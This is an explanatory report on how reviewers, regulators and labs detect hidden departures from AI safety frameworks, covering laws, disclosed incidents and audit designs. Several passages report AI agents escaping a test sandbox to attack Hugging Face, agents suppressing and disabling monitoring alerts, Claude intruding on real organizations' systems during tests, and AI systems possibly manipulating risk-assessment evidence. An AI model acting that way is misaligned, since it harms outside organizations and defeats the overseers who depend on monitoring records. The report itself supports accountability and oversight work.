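# Detecting concealed departures from safety policy at AI labs

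## What do AI labs promise, and what counts as a gap?

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out the dangers they test their models for, the results that would oblige them to act, and what they would then do. The dangers are catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system that its developers can no longer control. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

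Labs wrote these frameworks as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to keep theirs. Outsiders still have few ways to check whether labs comply, because the tests run on a lab's own computers, its own staff interpret most of the results, and the lab decides what to publish. Departures from policy are therefore hard to find even when nobody is hiding them, and harder when someone is, because the people hiding them know the records better than an outside reviewer can.

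### One model, from test to release

Suppose a lab has nearly finished training a new model. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, each slightly different from the last, and the lab will release one of them.

Before it does, staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could do serious harm, either at someone's request or on its own. Testers might ask for help with a difficult laboratory procedure, or let the model act on its own in a simulated computer network. They often test a version without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. A lab's promises at this stage cover which tests it will run, on which version, and how hard the testers will try to draw out the model's abilities.

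Staff then compare the results with a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections, including filters against dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and bounties for people who find ways around them.

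The next step is the release gate, a check that the model must pass before anyone deploys it, inside the company or to the public. Usually a senior person or a committee reviews the results and the safeguards and signs off. A lab may have one gate for staff use and another for public release. Outsiders easily overlook the internal gate because a model can be in use inside a company well before any customer sees it. When the lab releases the model to the public, it issues a system card, a document that reports its tests and safeguards. The lab writes this card itself, and most outsiders will never see any other evidence. Labs also make promises about what they will do after release, such as watching for misuse and testing the model again if it changes enough.

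Much of a framework is not a promise. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also publishes roadmaps and will grade itself against their targets. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so missing one is not a breach. The framework also changes often. Version 3.4, in effect from July 8, 2026, was the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in under five months, so a reviewer has to establish which version applied on the day of a decision before asking whether anyone departed from it.

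### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether a lab follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the lab carries it out are good enough for the risks. Because a lab can keep every promise in a weak framework, a compliance review that finds no deviation does not show that the lab is safe, even if the reviewer missed nothing. A lab can also break a strict rule and release a model that harms no one.

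The line between compliance and adequacy is less tidy in practice because it depends on how a lab words its promises. Anthropic gives numbers for one threshold, on automated AI research, so a reviewer can at least look for a calculation. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include such automation. Elsewhere the policy calls for a "strong argument" that a risk is low, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ a great deal from another's. A compliance reviewer can confirm that someone wrote an argument and that the right people accepted it, but whether the argument is strong is a question of adequacy. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk relative to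 what their competitors have released, so compliance depends partly on facts about other firms.

Labs have an incentive to write vague policies, because reviewers can identify when a lab breaks a precise rule, but a promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break.

### One set of facts, four explanations

Suppose the invented lab's framework contains the sentence "we will evaluate each model before release". The lab ran its biological-weapons tests on the March 3 checkpoint, continued training for three weeks, and then released the March 24 checkpoint. The system card presents the March 3 scores as those of the released model.

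This may be an honest error. An engineer meant to test the final version, a script loaded the wrong file, and nobody noticed.

A gap may develop through gradual drift. Suppose that two years ago a lab repeated every test on the final checkpoint. Then, under a tight deadline, the team repeated only half. Nothing bad happened, so half became the habit, and later the team repeated none. No one decided to drop the rule. New staff learned the practice from colleagues and would sincerely tell a reviewer that this is how the lab does it.

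Or someone did notice, and asked whether the March 3 scores were good enough. The framework doesn't define "each model", so the head of policy ruled that three more weeks of training did not make it a new model. That may be a defensible reading of vague wording, but a reviewer should be suspicious because the stricter reading would have delayed the launch, and the lab settled the question only after fixing the launch date.

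The remaining possibility is a concealed deviation, in which someone knows of a departure from policy and takes steps to hide it. In this case, the head of testing understands that the rule refers to the final version, has perhaps seen worse scores from a partial rerun, and writes the system card so that readers can't tell which version the reported scores came from.

A reviewer who compares the tested file with the released file will find the same mismatch whatever the explanation. To tell the explanations apart, the reviewer needs evidence of who knew, when they knew, and what they did next. Relevant evidence includes staff messages, the date on the policy ruling, the lab's habits at earlier releases, and any trace of a later test run that the system card leaves out. A reviewer may prove that a gap exists and never learn which kind it was.

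Gaps can also change kind over time. If the engineer discovers the wrong file a week after launch and a manager says to leave it alone, the departure was an error and the concealment began afterwards. A lab that publishes a convenient reading in its system card isn't hiding it. If the lab keeps the same reading in a private memo while stating publicly that it "tested the model before release", that is close to concealment, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether it qualifies.

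The type of deviation affects the detection probability, which is the chance that a review finds a deviation if there is one. People don't hide errors they haven't noticed. Drift leaves a trail across several releases, and people who adopt a convenient reading of a policy often write it down so that they can defend it later. Only someone concealing a deviation shapes the evidence to keep a reviewer from finding it, so a method that catches most honest errors may catch far fewer concealed deviations.

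### Who hides what, and from whom

People inside an AI company, as well as the public, often don't know whether it is following its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between those who carry out a framework and practically everyone else, including senior management, the board of directors and many employees.

A testing team that is running late may skip a test and hide this from management. Management may tell the board that a model passed every gate when it passed one of them on a promise to finish the work later. Or the company as a whole may know and keep it from customers, regulators and the public. How a reviewer can investigate depends on who is hiding the gap. Managers whom a team has deceived have good reason to open the files. If the managers are hiding something, they have a motive to interfere with the interviews they arrange and the document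 requests they approve, so the reviewer needs a route to the board. If the whole leadership is involved, the reviewer has to rely on evidence the leadership does not control, or on an employee who objects.

At an AI lab, the AI systems themselves could also be responsible for concealment. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the assessors should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

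Concealment takes a few familiar forms. The simplest is omission. The invented lab leaves the checkpoint date out of its system card, and every sentence in the card can still be literally true. Someone can go further and alter records, by changing the date in the results file or by writing the approval memo in April and dating it March. The lab can also coach staff before interviews, down to an agreed phrase such as "we test all our models before release". Employees may also censor themselves without anyone telling them to, a milder problem that Homewood and colleagues list among the obstacles to reviews.

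The last method is to restrict what the reviewer sees. The lab hands over summary reports but withholds the full list of test runs, so even a reviewer who samples honestly is working from a selection chosen to mislead. This is particularly hard to object to because a lab has good reasons to restrict access. Its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are worth stealing, and Homewood and colleagues themselves suggest that a company can limit security risks by being selective about what it shares. When a lab refuses access on security grounds, the reviewer can't tell from the refusal whether the lab is hiding something.

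### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covering ten topics, including how they review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using one extensively inside the company. Developers choose the framework's thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic as trusting companies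 to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. California is still working out how to implement the law.

Two parts of the statute apply to the invented lab. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results with each new or "substantially modified" model, and it may do so in the system card. But the developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so it helps define what triggers the duty. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception covers only the statement, so a lab that tested the wrong checkpoint by accident may be excused for what it wrote in the system card but has still failed to comply.

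The framework that applies under the law may not be a lab's best-known safety policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not automatically a breach of the statute. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has already publicly alleged a violation, saying that OpenAI has not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

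New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says the act requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework from January 1, 2027. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The final law also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

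Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report material deviations and has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

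The European Union's AI Act gives developers a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they meet it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, that X signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta has not signed. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. It still regards technical dialogue with developers as its "first tool of choice", according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

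Its powers against concealment are nonetheless the strongest of the four. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for every level of access that a developer's own employees have, including access to model weights and source code. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators look at, and it can reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete or misleading information.

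| Law | Duties or powers in force | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2028, for frameworks and audits | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
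| EU, AI Act | August 2, 2026, for enforcement | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

For a developer just above the $500 million line, a single maximum penalty in California is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. The European fine increases with the company's size. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can also fine a developer for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and for refusing access to a model. The article does not explicitly list breach of a lab's own framework as a ground for a fine, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

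## Which gaps have come to light, and how were they found?

Most known cases of an AI lab departing, or allegedly departing, from its stated safety practices date from 2026. California's law took effect that January and gave watchdogs a legal text to hold labs to. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had reached the internet during tests meant to be sealed off from it. Few cases are settled. In some, the company denies breaking any promise, and in others it admits a failure that nobody has shown to be deliberate.

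### Outsiders who compared published documents

The easiest way to find a gap is to compare a lab's framework with its system cards, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's in September 2026.

OpenAI already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it published a second in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The new policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. On the loss-of-control scale, a Tier 2 model can do sustained work at the level of a human expert and reliably evade several methods of detection. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping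 human control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers or has a section matching any of the four categories, as Forlini reported on September 14. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times that year. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

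Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on the exact wording. In Forlini's account, the company promised to assess each new model in all four categories and assign a tier in each, but the actual wording is looser. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it gives no tier table for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It does commit to documenting its results in a model report and to publishing details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but it never explicitly promises to publish the tier a model received. OpenAI may have assigned tiers to all of these models without publishing them, or it may never have assigned any, and outsiders can't tell which. A reviewer with access could probably find out in an afternoon by asking for the model reports.

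The missing tier label makes little practical difference for cyber offense, because readers can more or less infer the tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, which is close to the newer framework's definition of Tier 3. The omission is more serious for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, so readers have nothing from which to infer a tier. SB 53 also requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, whether or not OpenAI promised to publish tier numbers.

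The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, within about a week of the model's release. OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

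OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

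Even on OpenAI's reading, the outcome depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders could dispute the wording because OpenAI had published it, but they could not examine how the experts had reached their judgment.

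No public ruling has settled either allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny investigations, so outsiders may not learn of any state investigation into the risk tiers unless the office files a case.

### A company that came under attack

California has sued OpenAI over its testing. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment (a sandbox) and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

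The alleged gap is between that event and what OpenAI had told the public. The state says OpenAI gave assurances that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the event, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the last allegation is right, a reader of public documents could not have found the breach, because the policies were private.

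The attorney general's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). When it served the subpoena, the office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. It sued on November 16. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

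The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, which bears more directly on concealment than the hack does. It says the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also says OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims at the start of a lawsuit, and a company may resist a subpoena for ordinary legal reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or limiting what it hands to an opponent.

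An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the state's account, saying that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that since July it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Some of the state's evidence does come from OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October, for instance, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which a reviewer would want to know before relying on the monitoring records.

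The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30 that it was also examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026). The commission plans to request information from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and published a report on the Hugging Face incident. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, so a lab's public description of its tests could become evidence if the lab didn't run the tests as described.

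### Labs that searched their own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. These were supposed to run without internet access, and the instructions given to the model, Claude, described a simulation with no connection. But in some tests built by one outside partner, a configuration error had left the machines connected to the open internet. In several of these tests, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

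The false statement was in a prompt, so Anthropic had not broken a public promise by making it. But the isolation still mattered for safety, because Anthropic ran the tests without the cyber safeguards that come with a released model, as labs normally do. The supposed lack of a connection was therefore a main protection for everyone else.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search so much material quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

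Anthropic came across the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The set included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system in January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included every transcript from the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, along with many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of a connection, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

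Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, even though Anthropic held every transcript and had a strong reason to look. The search left out a whole set of relevant files, so the problem seems to have been the sampling frame, the list of records from which a reviewer draws. An outside reviewer who accepted the list of 141,000 transcripts and read each one perfectly would also have missed the incident. Anthropic noticed the omission while preparing to show its files to METR, so METR's involvement helped before METR had reported anything.

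The final search has its own weakness because Anthropic used Claude to judge transcripts of Claude's behavior. But the second pass found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

Anthropic took months to find the incidents in records it already had. Brinsa dates the earliest of the first three to April, about three months before Anthropic found them, and says the two affected organizations that the company reached had noticed nothing. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the first three a containment failure and contrasted them with OpenAI's case, in which models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During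 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that by October the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic has also reported lapses under its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it published its first review of its own compliance. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to some provisional tests. It also might have gotten slightly better performance from the model in some evaluations by using standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

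These are small failures, and the company deserves some credit for publishing them. It could catch the late evaluations because the policy set a fixed interval between tests, so reviewers had a date to check. The weak elicitation is more worrying in principle, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. In a self-review, the company also decides what counts as a lapse and what to publish, so a list of minor lapses doesn't rule out major ones.

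### An employee who spoke to a director

The oldest well-known case dates from late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major models before release, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it.

OpenAI's management did not tell the directors about this breach. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes an employee asking an independent director about it after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The public found out in June 2024, about a year and a half after the test, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*.

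Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The spokesperson who gave the first, false answer may not have known it was wrong. In a large company, the people who answer questions about a test may work in a different department from the people who ran it, which can make an honest mistake hard to tell from a lie.

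This gap came to light because someone who knew about both the approval rule and the test was willing to raise it with a director. No system card or published framework would have exposed it, because the rule was internal, the test was small, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 publicly until March 2023.

### Studies that score companies

Researchers have also tried to compare companies systematically. Some studies score what companies promise, and others score what companies can be seen to have done. The results are easy to confuse because both are usually percentages.

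*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management principles from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. The scores measure the adequacy of the companies' commitments and don't show whether any company follows its framework.

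Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) also concerns promises. It reports on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A company that drops a rule from its framework and then follows the new version has no compliance gap, even if it has become much less safe. If it stops following the rule before deleting it, there is a gap until the deletion. A reviewer therefore has to compare the dates of policy changes with the dates of releases.

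*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, comes closer to scoring conduct. Sixteen companies had signed up to eight commitments that the White House announced in 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers turned these into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

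A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence to earn a point. The company may still protect its model weights, and may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. A company can also score well by publishing a convincing account of tests that it ran badly or never ran. The study measures what companies disclose about their conduct, and how closely this matches what they do is unknown. Wang and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

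The researchers gave OpenAI the highest score in 2025, but a year later it was facing both the Midas Project's allegations and the California lawsuit. Such a score is therefore little help in detecting hidden gaps. The score isn't necessarily wrong, because it covers the White House commitments and the promises now in dispute are different ones.

### The cases by route of discovery

| Route of discovery | Case | Delay before discovery | Company's response |
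|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog compared public documents | OpenAI: no published risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | About three months from the first release, under two weeks from the last | Says it complies with the law |
| Watchdog compared public documents | OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | About a week | Says its framework did not require them |
| Victim told the lab | OpenAI: agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | Days | Disclosed the attack; says the lawsuit singles it out |
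| Lab searched its records after a competitor's disclosure | Anthropic: three incidents in tests wrongly connected to the internet | About three months for the earliest | Disclosed them and called them a containment failure |
| Lab prepared files for an outside reviewer | Anthropic: a fourth incident of the same kind | About seven months | Disclosed it and widened the search |
| Lab reviewed its own compliance | Anthropic: late evaluations and other lapses | Up to about a year | Reported them and judged the risk minimal |
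| Employee told a director | Microsoft and OpenAI: GPT-4 test in India without approval | About a year and a half until the public knew | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |

The table can't show how often labs break their promises. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times labs could have departed from their policies and how many times they did, and nobody outside the labs has either number. The table contains only gaps that someone found and made public, so it would omit a skipped internal test that nobody noticed or disclosed.

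The count also depends on how people define a case. California's lawsuit centers on one attack but refers to more than 80 losses of control, and the Midas Project counts separate violations where the table has a single row. Readers also cannot rank companies by their number of rows, because a lab that never looked for gaps would have no rows. Anthropic has three partly because it searched its own records and published what it found.

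The delays are misleading in a similar way. The Hugging Face attack came to light within days because the victim noticed it. Watchdogs took between about a week and three months, but they had only public documents, so they could find only gaps that those documents revealed. Most of the other gaps took months or longer to surface, and the table leaves out those that have not yet been found.

Nobody has proved in any of these cases that people inside a lab knew of a departure from policy and hid it. California alleges something close to this, and Microsoft's first denial might look like it, but most of the other cases are disputed readings or admitted mistakes. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how often reviewers would catch deliberate concealment. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although nobody is known to have hidden it.

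## Who reviews AI labs now, what may they see, and who pays them?

Anthropic came across its fourth incident while preparing files for METR, a reviewer it had chosen to work with. Most outside review of AI labs is also by invitation. The lab decides whether to have a review, who does it and which files to share. The yearly audits that Illinois will require don't begin until 2028.

Researchers have published two detailed designs for stricter reviews. One is organized by what the reviewer reads, and the other by how much confidence the result deserves. Both help clarify what current reviews could and couldn't find.

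### What a reviewer could read

Homewood and colleagues sort a lab's information into four kinds. Structural information covers how the company means to govern itself, and includes organization charts, board minutes, system cards and signed statements from managers. Procedural information covers how the company turns those intentions into routines, and includes process documents, internal reports and approval emails. Operational information comes from watching or questioning people at work, through staff interviews, message threads, meetings, and walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish. Technical information comes from the models and the machines that run them, and includes test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

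The invented lab tested its March 3 checkpoint but released the March 24 one. A reviewer with only structural information would see a system card with no checkpoint date and perhaps board minutes recording that testing was complete. Procedural records might include a test report dated March 3, which would give the reviewer reason to ask questions if nobody had changed the date. In an interview, an engineer might mention that training continued for three more weeks. With technical access, the reviewer could compare the tested file with the released one and confirm that they differ.

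Homewood and colleagues combine these sources into three packages. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) reads structural information at a time that suits the company. The company then announces that a review took place, and it need not delay anything because of the findings. The more ambitious version adds procedural records, staff interviews and a firm that specializes in evaluating AI models. The review is annual, and the company publishes the overall result. The comprehensive version uses all four kinds of information and more outside experts. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas.

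The minimalist review would do little to detect concealment, because the company writes nearly everything the reviewer reads. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural information alone may not reveal compliance gaps. A lab that commissioned such a review could still truthfully say that an outside firm had reviewed its compliance.

For the two fuller versions, someone first has to translate the framework into controls, which are specific checks that the lab either passes or fails. For example, "We will evaluate each model before release" might become a rule that the tested file and the released file must have the same identifier. This takes work, but it makes the lab decide what its promises mean before a launch date depends on the answer.

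No single type of firm has all the skills needed to review whether AI labs comply with their safety policies. Homewood and colleagues judge that the Big Four accounting firms have long experience with compliance reviews and confidential material but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research know advanced AI well but have less experience with confidential material, and had never conducted a compliance review when the paper appeared in 2025. Homewood and colleagues therefore favor pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation organization.

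### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, each indicating how much confidence can be placed in an audit's conclusion. It also distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads the replies. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view.

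| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
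| 2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; ongoing access to safety-related messages | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties or tampering with the monitoring |
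| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not deceiving them. A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical. Brundage and colleagues borrow accounting's distinction between errors and fraud, and expect audits at these levels to find some errors but to be less likely to find fraud.

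A level 2 audit might still catch a concealed deviation. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one the company has deployed. At the invented lab, this could expose the mismatch if the head of testing had only written a misleading system card. It would probably fail if that person had also steered the auditor towards other releases. One of the paper's sample conclusions for level 2 is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". That conclusion covers only one release, at a company the auditors presumed to be honest.

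The two detection columns show what the designers expect. Brundage and colleagues give no measured detection rates, so "most concealment" does not stand for a measured percentage. Several of the paper's many authors also work for organizations that could be hired to do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These authors know the work well but would also benefit if demand for it grew.

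In January 2026 the authors considered level 1 achievable and counted METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of 2026. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, partly because both depend on tools such as tamper-evident logs and full accounts of computing use. They thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 possible late that year, but they called both dates uncertain. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2, in which auditors still presume the company is honest, as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

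### What companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for two kinds of outside review. For the first, a compliance review, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy describes this review in only two sentences, and Anthropic doesn't specify who may do the work, what the reviewer may see or whether anyone outside the company will learn the result.

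The other kind of review covers Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors may not be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The reviewer's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Apart from confidential information, the reviewer may publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

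Anthropic must hold such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 Risk Report.

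Anthropic's policy attaches its best safeguards to a review of adequacy and gives the compliance review no comparable protections. Anthropic may well apply the same standards to both, but a reader of the policy can't assume so.

For its August report, Anthropic gave its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and included the model's review of the report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model can read far more than a small human team, so this could become a useful way to search for gaps. The review is still internal, because Anthropic built the model and decided what it could read.

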